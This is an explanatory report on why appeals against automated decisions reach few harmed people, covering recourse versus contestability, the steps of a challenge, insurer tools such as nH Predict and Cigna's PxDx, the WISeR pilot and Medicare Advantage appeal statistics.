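# Why contestability mechanisms for automated decisions reach so few of the people harmed

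## What does it mean to contest an automated decision?

Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed if it is wrong. The word has become common because insurers, banks and public agencies now use software to make or shape decisions about medical care, credit and benefit payments, and the usual safeguard against mistakes is a right to appeal. People often don't use that right. In US Medicare Advantage plans, private insurance plans that provide Medicare benefits mainly to people aged 65 and over, only 11.5% of refused care requests led to an appeal in 2024, although 80.7% of those appeals changed the decision. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have all written about contestability, but they do not always define it the same way.

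### What counts as an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or that software shapes so strongly that the human who signs off rarely changes it. Such a decision is a denial when it refuses all or part of the care, payment or benefit that someone asked for.

The second half of the definition covers cases that a statute may leave out. Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, explains "meaningful" in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under this guidance, a person has to look at the case before the decision takes effect, understand the system's limits and have the authority to change the outcome. Spot checks are not enough, because they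 would leave some decisions unchecked. If a clocking-in system flags an employee as late and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning, the decision is not solely automated. A credit limit is solely automated if a bank's software sets it and nobody looks at the case unless the customer complains.

Many real arrangements fall between the manager and the bank. A clerk may approve hundreds of recommendations a day and alter almost none of them. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, which suggests that such clerks are not rare. The clerk's signature offers little protection to the person affected and can make a challenge harder. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that the person must then work out how the human used the recommendation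 as well as whether it was any good.

### Two responses to a refused loan

Suppose a bank's software refuses someone a loan. In much of the computer science literature, the response is advice. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs they control. Its hypothetical applicant receives a list of options, any one of which would get the loan approved: go from five credit cards to three, cut current debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account. The paper proposes adding such a list to the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants.

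Let *x* stand for the applicant's recorded features and *f* for the model, which returns −1 for a refusal and +1 for an approval. The calculation finds the easiest change *a*, among those open to this applicant, for which *f*(*x* + *a*) = +1. Sometimes no such change exists, for instance because the model gives heavy weight to age. The calculation takes both the model and the bank's record of *x* as given, so it assumes that the applicant is the one who must change.

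Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish contestability from recourse in the computer scientists' sense, which offers a way to change a decision assumed to be valid. On their account, someone contesting the refusal presumes that it may be incorrect and looks for evidence against it. Suppose the bank's file shows a default on an earlier loan that the applicant in fact repaid on time. Closing two credit cards would not fix that error; the bank needs to correct the file and decide again.

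The example of the false default comes from *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, in which Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) suggest that every refusal letter describe the profile that would have earned an approval. Applicants who believe they already fit it could appeal to a named authority, and everyone else would have until a stated date to make the changes needed to fit it.

A letter that only tells rejected applicants how to improve their chances can do them real harm. Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, observe that research on algorithmic recourse assumes the decision was correct and leaves the applicant to reapply with new inputs. A person whose file wrongly lists a default could therefore spend a year paying down debt to make up for someone else's clerical error. An explanation that helps someone reapply also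 usually won't help them contest the decision. A rejected job applicant can use the information that one more internship would have secured an interview. To challenge the rejection, as Huang and Grote note, the same applicant may need to know that a white candidate with an identical record would have got the interview. That information is useless as career advice, and the employer has less reason to volunteer it.

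In law and ordinary speech, "recourse" means any route by which an affected person can seek correction, whether an appeal, a complaint, a review or a lawsuit. "Algorithmic recourse" has a narrower meaning, which is changing one's inputs to the system to get a different decision.

Definitions of contestability differ in breadth. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 submissions on a proposed Australian framework for AI ethics and found agreement that contestability protects individuals, but little agreement on what it is. Huang and Grote define it narrowly, as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Machine*, define it more practically, as "the ability to effectively challenge a decision". The narrow definition is useful for judging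 explanations, but a clear and complete letter could satisfy it even if the recipient were too ill to reply. The practical definition is better for studying how many people get a wrong decision corrected.

### The steps a challenge must pass

To challenge an automated decision successfully, a person has to first learn of it, then see that it may be wrong, know that they can challenge it, file in time, supply evidence, get a real review and receive a remedy. Somebody then has to fix the cause of the error so that it doesn't harm other people.

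Landau and colleagues call notice a prerequisite of contestability, but institutions do not always give it. Lyons and colleagues cite reports by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, on US states that used algorithms and failed to tell people about a decision, explained it inadequately, or gave them too little information about how to appeal.

It is hard for the person who receives a decision to see that it may be wrong. Landau and colleagues list several possible causes of error. The training data may be biased, the software may not follow the program's legal rules, staff may misread what it recommends, and a probabilistic tool will make some errors even when everyone does everything right. An applicant can observe none of these from home. The one error they might spot is a mistake in their personal file, but Freiesleben and colleagues note that people typically know only the information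 they entered themselves, and the bank may also hold public records that belong to someone else with the same name.

People who suspect an error need somewhere to appeal. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey of 519 social media users, which found that some platforms had no review process and that users who did appeal often got no instructions on how to begin. Even people who know where to appeal may be unable to file in time. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano imagine a hospital patient on a morphine drip, able to concentrate for only a few hours a day, whose insurer has declined to pay for a treatment because it was "non-routine".

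The evidence comes next, and how much a person needs depends on its purpose. Huang and Grote separate evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn the decision. Proof that the old loan was repaid might do both. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the explanations which software commonly generates fall short of the second standard, since they can show that the model errs somewhere near the applicant's case but not in the case itself. They propose stronger kinds of evidence:

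- **Incorrect data.** The applicant proves that the file is wrong and that the corrected file would have produced an approval.
- **Disagreement between equally good models.** Developers make arbitrary choices when they train a model, and other choices would have given a model that performs just as well overall. Suppose that 100 such models assess the applicant's data, and 60 refuse while 40 approve. Whichever answer those data really support, at least 40 of the models have got it wrong.
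- **Facts the model never considered.** A student whom software accuses of cheating might produce early drafts and handwritten notes.

People can often collect early drafts or proof of repayment without the institution's help. But to show that a corrected file would have produced an approval, an applicant needs to know what data the bank used and to try the corrected values on its model. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend that institutions allow both. Applicants also depend on the institution for the 100 models, which it would have to train and run.

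A real review must do more than rerun the same software on the same faulty file. The ICO's draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) describes a trained reviewer who has the original data, must consider any new evidence and can change the outcome. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adds that the review should be prompt and impartial. The person must then receive the remedy itself, such as money or treatment, and not just a letter announcing it.

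The applicant does not control the last step. If the false default came from a faulty data feed, other customers probably have false defaults too, and correcting one applicant's file does not fix theirs. The ICO advises organisations to watch for reviewers who regularly change decisions, because that may point to a fault in the system. An applicant who has won has no particular reason to pursue the matter, and may never learn that the fault affected others.

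### How small losses add up

The numbers in the table below are invented. The table starts with 1,000 people who received a wrong denial and shows how many are left if 90%, 80% or 70% of those remaining get through each step.

| Step (invented numbers) | 90% pass each step | 80% pass each step | 70% pass each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Learn of the decision | 900 | 800 | 700 |
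| See that it may be wrong | 810 | 640 | 490 |
| Know there is a route | 729 | 512 | 343 |
| File in time | 656 | 410 | 240 |
| Supply the evidence | 590 | 328 | 168 |
| Get a real review and win | 531 | 262 | 118 |
| Receive the remedy | 478 | 210 | 82 |

Even if 90% of people pass each step, more than half drop out before the end. At a 70% pass rate, about one in twelve finishes.

In the middle column, people appeal 41% of denials (the appeal rate), and reviewers fully or partly overturn 64% of the denials appealed (the reversal rate). Reach, the share of wrong denials that recourse corrects, is only 21%. An agency that published just the reversal rate would appear to run a fairly generous appeals system.

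In practice, some denials are correct, so appeal and reversal rates mix sound decisions with unsound ones and don't directly measure what share of the people harmed a mechanism reaches. The chance of losing someone also varies by step and by person.

Part of that unevenness comes from administrative burden, meaning the work of learning and following an institution's procedures and the psychological strain of dealing with it. Landau and colleagues mention confusing procedures, burdensome paperwork and time away from work or caregiving.

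People can contest a decision more easily when they have social capital, meaning relationships they can draw on for help, such as with a persistent doctor, a lawyer or a relative who knows the system. Karusala and colleagues conducted interviews about land and housing schemes near Chennai and affordable housing around Boston, where no algorithms were yet in use. They found that clear information was necessary but not sufficient, and that intermediaries such as NGO staff and lawyers did much of the work that made contesting possible.

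### A corrected decision can still have done harm

Reach measures how many wrong decisions recourse corrects, not how much harm those decisions cause. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe someone who needs a loan to buy a car, the car to get to a well-paid job, and the job to support a family. If the bank refuses the loan by mistake and corrects itself three months later, the job may have gone to someone else. That delay could be within the rules, since the ICO's draft guidance gives an organisation one month to act on a challenge and two more if the request is complex.

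The knock-on effects of a decision can be large. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano cite a New Jersey study of people whose driving licences the state had suspended, in which 42% reported losing their jobs, and 45% of those who had lost a job could not find another. Those suspensions were not necessarily errors, and a correct decision can still do serious harm. A wrong decision may do almost none if the institution reverses it the same day. Challenging a decision also takes time and causes worry, even for people who win.

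### Contesting a decision and overseeing a system

An appeal deals with one case, after the decision, and only if somebody brings it. Oversight means arrangements that detect, correct and deter errors across a whole decision system. In its checklist on human intervention, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, wants those arrangements to have clear definitions, proper documentation, staff training and technical safeguards, all of which can be in place before anyone complains.

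Appeals can still inform oversight. Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies monitor the number and nature of challenges, since a high rate may reveal a flaw serious enough to justify redesigning a system or shutting it down. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, should supplement systemic governance.

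## How do insurers use software to refuse care?

US health insurers can refuse to pay for care before a patient receives it, partway through, or after the bill arrives. Software now plays a part at all three points. Two long-running lawsuits, one about nursing home stays and one about inexpensive tests and treatments, concern how large a part software plays, but neither has reached trial.

### From the doctor's order to the denial letter

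Suppose a doctor wants a patient with a broken hip to go from hospital to a nursing home for rehabilitation. Many insurers require prior authorization, which means they must approve the care before the patient gets it. The doctor's office sends a request with codes for the diagnosis and the service, along with some of the patient's medical records.

The simplest software compares codes. The insurer lists the diagnoses for which it will pay for a service, and the program flags any request that pairs the service with a diagnosis that isn't on the list. Anything the codes leave out has no effect on the result.

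A predictive model uses the records of earlier patients to estimate, for example, how many days a patient will spend in a nursing home, given their age and injury. The estimate may be accurate on average but far off for someone who catches pneumonia in the second week.

Language models can search the records themselves. If an insurer pays for back surgery only after six weeks of physical therapy, a language model can search the doctor's notes for evidence of the therapy. It won't find any if a different clinic gave the therapy and nobody sent that clinic's records.

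A clinician usually has to sign a denial on medical grounds before it goes out. Many states require a company doctor to review such claims, according to a 2023 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. State regulators told the reporters they expect these doctors to examine patient records and use their own expertise, but a signature alone doesn't show whether the doctor did either.

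When coverage of a nursing home stay is ending, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, requires the home to give the patient a short notice. The patient gets a detailed explanation only after appealing, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). Patients therefore have to choose whether to appeal before they have seen the full reasons for the decision.

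### nH Predict and care after hospital

UnitedHealth Group owns both UnitedHealthcare, which sells Medicare Advantage plans, and naviHealth, which manages patients' care after they leave the hospital. Since July 2019, naviHealth has reviewed nursing home stays for UnitedHealthcare's plans, using a tool called nH Predict.

UnitedHealth Group describes nH Predict as a planning aid. It uses the experience of similar patients to estimate how long someone will stay in a nursing home, how much therapy and help they will need, how much they will recover, where they will go next and whether they may return to hospital. About 2,000 care coordinators, including nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals, work with patients and nursing homes. Coordinators can approve care but not deny it. Doubtful cases go to about 122 medical directors, all physicians. The company says that only these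 directors issue denials, and that they review each case individually and do not rely on nH Predict.

Even on this account, coordinators use the tool to help set the date when they review whether a patient still needs to stay. A patient with a short predicted stay could therefore face that review, and the first risk of losing coverage, sooner. The company responds that coordinators use their own clinical judgment to set the schedule, and that Medicare requires periodic assessments anyway. Its account relies on sworn statements by its own witnesses, which have not yet been tested at trial.

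The plaintiffs in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, however, allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off coverage. The Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that ten patients or their families say the patients still needed care and had to pay for it themselves or go without. Three of the eight plaintiffs now named are the estates of people who have died.

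By far the most widely repeated allegation is that UnitedHealth used an AI with a 90% error rate. Social media posts presented this as breaking news in September 2026, but Potter (2026) pointed out in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the lawsuit dated from November 2023. The plaintiffs took the 90% from the share of denials reversed on appeal. That share is not the AI's error rate, because people who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't.

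In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. According to AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*, two survived: breach of contract, and breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts. UnitedHealthcare promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care, so the court must decide whether the company kept that promise. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) observed that the ruling separates how an insurer uses AI from whether the patient should have received the benefit, and that other plaintiffs could now sue on the same basis. Because of that separation, the plaintiffs could prove that software replaced doctors even if no one learns how many of the denials were medically wrong.

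The next major ruling concerned evidence. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated March 9, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over:

- documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to supplant doctors' decisions;
- the savings it projected on care after hospital, including when it bought naviHealth;
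- records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care;
- the records and membership of its internal AI Review Board.

Some of these files go back to 2017, before UnitedHealthcare's plans used the tool, so that the plaintiffs can compare practices before and after. The company does not have to produce nH Predict's source code or the data, rules and medical guidelines behind it, because the court was not persuaded that they are relevant to a contract claim. So the plaintiffs may learn what managers wanted from the tool but be unable to test its predictions. The court left the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions for later in the case.

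The order also cites an October 2024 report by the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase fits the plaintiffs' account. But UnitedHealthcare brought in naviHealth's staff and software together, so the increase doesn't show how much the software contributed. It also doesn't show how many of the extra denials were wrong.

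Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (May 2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them represent everyone affected. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027, four years after it began.

### PxDx and the 1.2-second review

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test in 2021 that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". The medical director whose signature was on the denial letter denied about 60,000 claims in a single month, according to internal records that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reviewed.

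Cigna's system, PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), is a simple code-matching program. Cigna listed tests and treatments along with the illnesses for which it would accept each one. The software picks out claims that don't match the list, and medical directors sign the denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters, putting the pace at 50 claims in 10 seconds. According to company records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

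Cigna said it was "incorrect" that its doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to give the reporters further details. It also pointed out that PxDx reviews happen after treatment, so a refusal leaves the patient with a bill rather than preventing the care.

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing and refusing a claim in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests themselves. Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay. PxDx made small claims worth refusing. When Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list in 2014, its staff estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Cigna added the test, although the staff had acknowledged in their presentation that doing so would "create a negative customer experience".

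The software did not make appealing any easier for the patient. In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Van Terheyden appealed over a $350 bill, with the help of a medical degree that few patients have. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which is hard to document without a test. Van Terheyden then went to an independent reviewer, who decided in his favour seven months after the blood test.

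The reporting led to lawsuits, including *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* in California. The plaintiffs allege that Cigna's health plans promise that a medical director will make the decision, but that PxDx makes it instead. Cigna argued that it had kept the promise because, by the plaintiffs' own account, doctors used the software. The judge rejected that reading in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), on the grounds that the plan's wording does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

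This was a ruling on what the plan means. At that stage the judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' description of PxDx was accurate, without deciding whether it was. The judge also dismissed every plaintiff's claim for the unpaid benefits, because none had identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money.

The judge did look at evidence on one factual point, and found that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. A Cigna medical officer swore that patients whose claims fail PxDx review receive a particular kind of letter, and that these three had no such letter on file. The court accepted this because the plaintiffs produced nothing to contradict it. One of the three was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named.

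According to the complaint, Cigna told Randall Rentsch in a 2016 denial letter that it had used PxDx to review his insurance claim, but he learned what that meant only from ProPublica's article in 2023. Cigna denies sending the letter. The judge dismissed two of his legal claims as too late and allowed a third, for breach of Cigna's duty to act in plan members' interests. Even people who sued, with lawyers to help them, could not reliably tell whether software had been used to deny their insurance claims.

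In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary and to help pay for common, low-cost tests and treatments. By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and two of the original six plaintiffs remained (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026). The schedule then in place set trial for November 30, 2027. Another class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

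### The case for automation

Insurers do have a case, because some care is useless or harmful and somebody has to pay for it. Muney told ProPublica that PxDx simply let Cigna cheaply identify the claims it already had a right to refuse, and that having doctors study each one would require many more doctors and raise the cost of medicine. UnitedHealth argues in its court filing that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly so that private plans would control costs, and that CMS expects them to check whether care is necessary.

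For patients, speed is the more attractive argument. Cigna says it built PxDx to "accelerate payment of claims for certain routine screenings", because the software can approve a correctly coded claim at once. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that some Medicare Advantage plans say AI helps clinicians make decisions and reduces paperwork. An automatic approval carries little risk for the patient, who gets the care the doctor ordered.

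An insurer could let software approve the easy cases quickly and have a doctor read the rest before denying any. Ron Howrigon, another former Cigna executive, doubted that fast approval was ever the purpose of PxDx, since Cigna had been paying these claims before. The evidence supports him on the nerve test, at least. Cigna was already paying every claim for it without review, so adding it to the list could not have sped up approvals by much.

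It is hard to tell how many insurers now use AI for these reviews. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together state regulators, surveyed 93 health insurers in 16 states and reported in May 2025 that 84% used AI or machine learning for some purpose. That figure includes uses such as fraud detection, so the share using AI to review care may be lower. It also depends on what each insurer counts as AI. A company that does not regard PxDx as an algorithm might leave it out.

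### What Medicare's rules say about algorithms

Medicare's rules allow Medicare Advantage plans to use algorithms, but the plans remain responsible for applying Medicare's coverage criteria to each patient. In a February 2024 memo, CMS gave an example nearly identical to the *Lokken* case. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital, but it may not end coverage based on that prediction alone. Someone must first reassess the patient and find that they no longer qualify.

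Medicare pays for a nursing home stay if, among other things, the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can in practice get it only as an inpatient. A prediction based on similar patients who went home after 17 days doesn't establish whether a particular patient still needs that care on day 18.

The rule is clear enough but difficult to enforce from outside. A patient may get the same letter whether a doctor reached the denial independently or copied it from a prediction. The difference is in the records of what the doctor opened and read, which the insurer holds. The *Lokken* plaintiffs needed a federal lawsuit to obtain them.

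### WISeR brings AI review to traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare, the government-run alternative to Medicare Advantage, has rarely made doctors ask permission before providing care. That changed on January 1, 2026, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, where CMS began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot will run until the end of 2031.

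Patients in these states now need approval for more than a dozen procedures, including certain steroid injections and back operations. Six technology companies review the requests, and CMS has invited them to use AI. Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that the companies can earn a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. Two safeguards are meant to offset this incentive to deny care. A human clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

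The second safeguard works only when somebody appeals, because companies keep their payment for a wrong denial that nobody challenges. If WISeR patients appealed and won as often as Medicare Advantage members did in 2024, companies would lose their payment on about 9% of denials.

The program had problems from the start. Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned. The public learned of those letters in October because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had sued for them. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes an earlier release of about 1,000 pages, which EFF says show widespread delays and denials and include reports of harm to patients. EFF is a critic of the program, but CMS's own letters support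 part of its account.

Other reports describe similar problems with WISeR. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous" and full of red tape, while federal officials defended prior authorization as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs. The Office of Senator Cantwell's *Snapshot Report* found longer waits in hospital association data from 16 hospitals in Washington State. Faster decisions are one of the main attractions of automation, but WISeR often failed to provide them in its first months. Some of the delays may be ordinary problems of starting a new program in a hurry.

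There is also evidence that WISeR is doing what CMS intended. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett in *JAMA* that compared the six states with others over the first six months. Use of epidural steroid injections fell by about 15%, and use of the other targeted services fell by about 20%. There was no significant change in the use of services that WISeR does not cover, so a general fall in medical care is unlikely to explain these declines.

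Some of that reduction may be care that patients needed. Experts consider these procedures low-value in general, but some patients benefit from them. The reduction may include people who didn't need the procedure, people who needed it but were denied, people still waiting for an answer, and people whose doctors stopped requesting it. The study's data also include patients outside Medicare, so they don't show the size of the effect on Medicare patients alone.

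Figures on approvals, denials and appeals would help separate these groups. In June 2026 the Office of Representative DelBene (2026) published a letter asking CMS for these figures by state, along with waiting times and the main reasons for dismissing requests.

### Nobody can count the AI-assisted denials

No public dataset appears to separate denials that involved AI from those that did not. The 2024 Medicare Advantage appeal figures combine denials from every kind of review, including those a doctor reached after an hour with the file and any a doctor approved in a second.

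Those figures therefore can't show whether software makes wrong denials more common. It might make them rarer, since a program applies the same criteria to everyone and doesn't get tired. The figures also can't show whether people appeal AI-assisted denials more or less often than other denials. A patient who doesn't know that software was involved has no reason to treat the denial differently.

WISeR comes closest to a usable comparison because researchers can use its start date and state borders to compare patients with and without the program. But it introduced prior authorization and AI at the same time, so a rise in denials or delays could come from the software or from the new requirement to seek approval. To separate the two effects, CMS would need to compare AI-assisted reviewers with reviewers who handle the same kinds of request without AI.

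## How does an insurance appeal work, and how many people make one?

Medicare Advantage patients appeal a denial through the same five-level process whether it came from a doctor or a computer program. Most appeals end at the first level, with the plan reversing its own decision, but most denials are never appealed.

### The five levels of a Medicare Advantage appeal

From 2026, Medicare Advantage plans have seven days to answer a standard request to approve care, down from 14, according to *Provider networks and prior authorization in Medicare Advantage* (2024), a report to Congress by its Medicare advisory commission, MedPAC. They have 72 hours to answer an urgent request. If a plan refuses to approve a knee operation, for example, the patient can appeal. The table gives the 2026 deadlines for care the patient has not yet received, mostly from Medicare's guide, *Appeals in Medicare health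 plans*.

| Level | Who decides | What the patient must do | Time allowed for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The plan | File within 65 days of the date on the denial notice | 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent |
| 2 | An independent reviewer | Nothing, because the plan forwards the case | 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent |
| 3 | An administrative law judge | File within 60 days; at least $200 must be at stake | No legal limit |
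| 4 | The Medicare Appeals Council | File within 60 days | No legal limit |
| 5 | A federal district court | File within 60 days; at least $1,960 must be at stake | Up to the court |

At the first level, called a reconsideration, the patient asks the plan to review the case again. The request has to identify the patient and the service and give reasons. A supporting note from a doctor helps. Patients can make urgent requests by phone, but many plans accept standard ones only in writing. According to CMS's *Reconsideration by the Medicare Advantage (Part C) Health Plan*, a plan must treat an appeal as urgent if a physician asks it to. A patient who asks without a physician's support has to convince the plan that waiting could seriously harm their health.

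If the plan upholds any part of its denial, it must send the file to an independent reviewer, which has been the company C2C Innovative Solutions since May 1, 2026. This forwarding is automatic except when the plan dismisses an appeal without deciding it. In that case, the patient must write to the reviewer within 65 days to challenge the dismissal, according to CMS's *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)*.

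From the third level on, the patient has to request each appeal. At the third level, a judge usually hears the patient's testimony by phone or video, although the patient can ask for a decision based on the written record alone. The Appeals Council then reviews the judge's decision, and a court can review the Council's.

The official deadlines for a standard request add up to 67 days from the first request to the independent reviewer's decision, not counting the time the patient takes to file or any 14-day extensions the rules allow. An urgent request should take nine days. The upper levels of appeal have no time limits, so they are of little use to someone who needs the operation soon.

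In 2021, the independent reviewer upheld the plan's decision in 96% of the urgent and pre-service cases it decided, according to MedPAC. Plans may reverse their denials at the first level whenever the patient has a good case, leaving the reviewer with the weak ones, or the reviewer may defer to plans too readily. The percentage alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

### When a plan stops paying for a nursing home stay

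A separate, much faster appeal applies when a plan has approved a nursing home stay and then decides to end coverage, as in the *Lokken* case. According to Medicare's guide *Fast appeals*, the home must give the patient a notice at least two days before coverage ends. The patient has until noon on the day before coverage ends to contact an independent reviewer, either Acentra Health or Commence, depending on the state.

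If the notice arrives on Monday and coverage ends on Wednesday, the patient has until noon on Tuesday to appeal. The reviewer asks the patient why coverage should continue, reads the medical records and decides by the close of business on the day after it has the information it needs. The decision could easily come on Thursday, and a patient who stays in the home and loses may have to pay for the care received after Wednesday.

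*New NOMNC and DENC Notices Effective January 1*, a bulletin for care providers, reports that since 2025 the notices for Medicare Advantage patients have reflected new rights to a fast appeal for people who ask after the noon deadline or have already stopped receiving the care.

A plan can send another termination notice a few days after a patient wins a fast appeal. *Policymakers Must Address Premature Terminations of Coverage by Medicare Advantage Plans* (Lipschutz, 2026) describes Mrs. S, an 82-year-old woman in Connecticut with multiple sclerosis who broke her leg falling out of her wheelchair. Her doctors expected her to need at least eight weeks in a nursing home, but her plan sent its first termination notice after seven days. She appealed that notice and five more over the next six weeks, spending about 20 hours a week gathering records and making calls. During that time she developed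 serious pressure wounds. After the last denial she gave up and left the nursing home, and her wounds got worse and she lost the leg.

Lipschutz works for the Center for Medicare Advocacy, which helps patients with these appeals and so sees the worst cases. But repeated notices are also common in data from Acentra, which reviews fast appeals in 29 states. It found that 27% of the termination notices it examined from Medicare Advantage plans were repeats within the same stay. One patient received 12 notices after winning earlier appeals. Since January 2025, a plan that has lost a fast appeal must state what has changed in the patient's condition before it ends coverage again. Lipschutz argues that plans are not taking this requirement seriously enough.

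Between May 2024 and April 2025, 93% of the nursing home appeals that reached Acentra came from Medicare Advantage members, who made up 51.6% of Medicare patients in the states it serves. Acentra sided with the patient in 48% of the Medicare Advantage cases, according to the American College of Physician Advisors' *News to Note* (2026), and in 77% of the repeat appeals. It also reported that 92% of patients still needed skilled nursing or therapy when the notice arrived. The 92% and 48% figures seem inconsistent unless they describe different groups of patients.

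Acentra Health's *Case Review Connections* (2025) reports that the number of fast appeals had risen by 198% since August 2019, while the Medicare population had grown by 10%.

### Who files the appeal

The patient, a representative or the patient's doctor can appeal. If the patient has not yet received the care, a treating doctor can appeal without being formally appointed as a representative but must tell the patient, according to C2C Innovative Solutions' (2026) manual for health plans.

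Nobody seems to know how often doctors file the appeal. Plans report patients' and doctors' appeals to CMS as a single total. Doctors' offices probably file a large share, since they usually make the original request and already hold the records. Some clinicians in MedPAC's focus groups said they had hired staff just to handle prior authorization.

The appeal rate therefore partly reflects how much time doctors' offices have for paperwork. A full-time appeals clerk at the doctor's office may win the case without the patient writing anything, but if the office is overstretched, the patient may have to prepare the appeal alone.

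### How many denials lead to an appeal

The best figures on Medicare Advantage come from KFF, a health policy research organisation that analyses the data plans submit to CMS. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) counts 52.8 million decisions in 2024. Plans refused 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%, in full or in part. A plan that partly refuses a request might, for example, approve 10 of 14 therapy sessions.

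At KFF's appeal rate of 11.5% and reversal rate of 80.7%, those denials led to roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals. About 3.6 million denials were never appealed, and the data don't show what happened in those cases. Some doctors will have sent a new request with a missing document attached or chosen another treatment, and some patients will have paid for the care themselves or gone without. A doctor in one of MedPAC's focus groups described a nervous patient with a lung mass who arrived for a scan, learned that her insurer had refused it, and didn't see the doctor again for eight months.

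The appeal rate rose from 7.5% in 2019 to about 11% by 2021 and has changed little since. The number of appeals has kept growing, from about 229,000 in 2021 to roughly twice that in 2024, because plans have more members and refuse more requests. The reversal rate stayed above 80% throughout.

These figures leave out most of the nursing home disputes described above because plans report only the reconsiderations they carry out themselves, and a fast appeal filed on time bypasses that step (CMS, 2020). Someone like Mrs. S could appeal six times without any of those appeals being counted in the 11.5%.

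Insurers also vary widely around the national averages. Appeal rates ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health, which owns Aetna, and reversal rates ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. Kaiser therefore reversed fewer than 1% of its denials on appeal. Unlike most insurers, Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and contracts with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors and reviewers may settle more disagreements informally before anyone needs to appeal.

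Denial rates can mislead in a similar way, because some insurers receive more requests per member than others. UnitedHealth refused 12.8% of requests and Elevance 4.2%, but Elevance received 3.0 requests per member and UnitedHealth 1.0. Multiplying the two figures gives about 13 denials a year for every 100 members at both companies. Centene had many requests and a high denial rate, and issued about 36 denials per 100 members.

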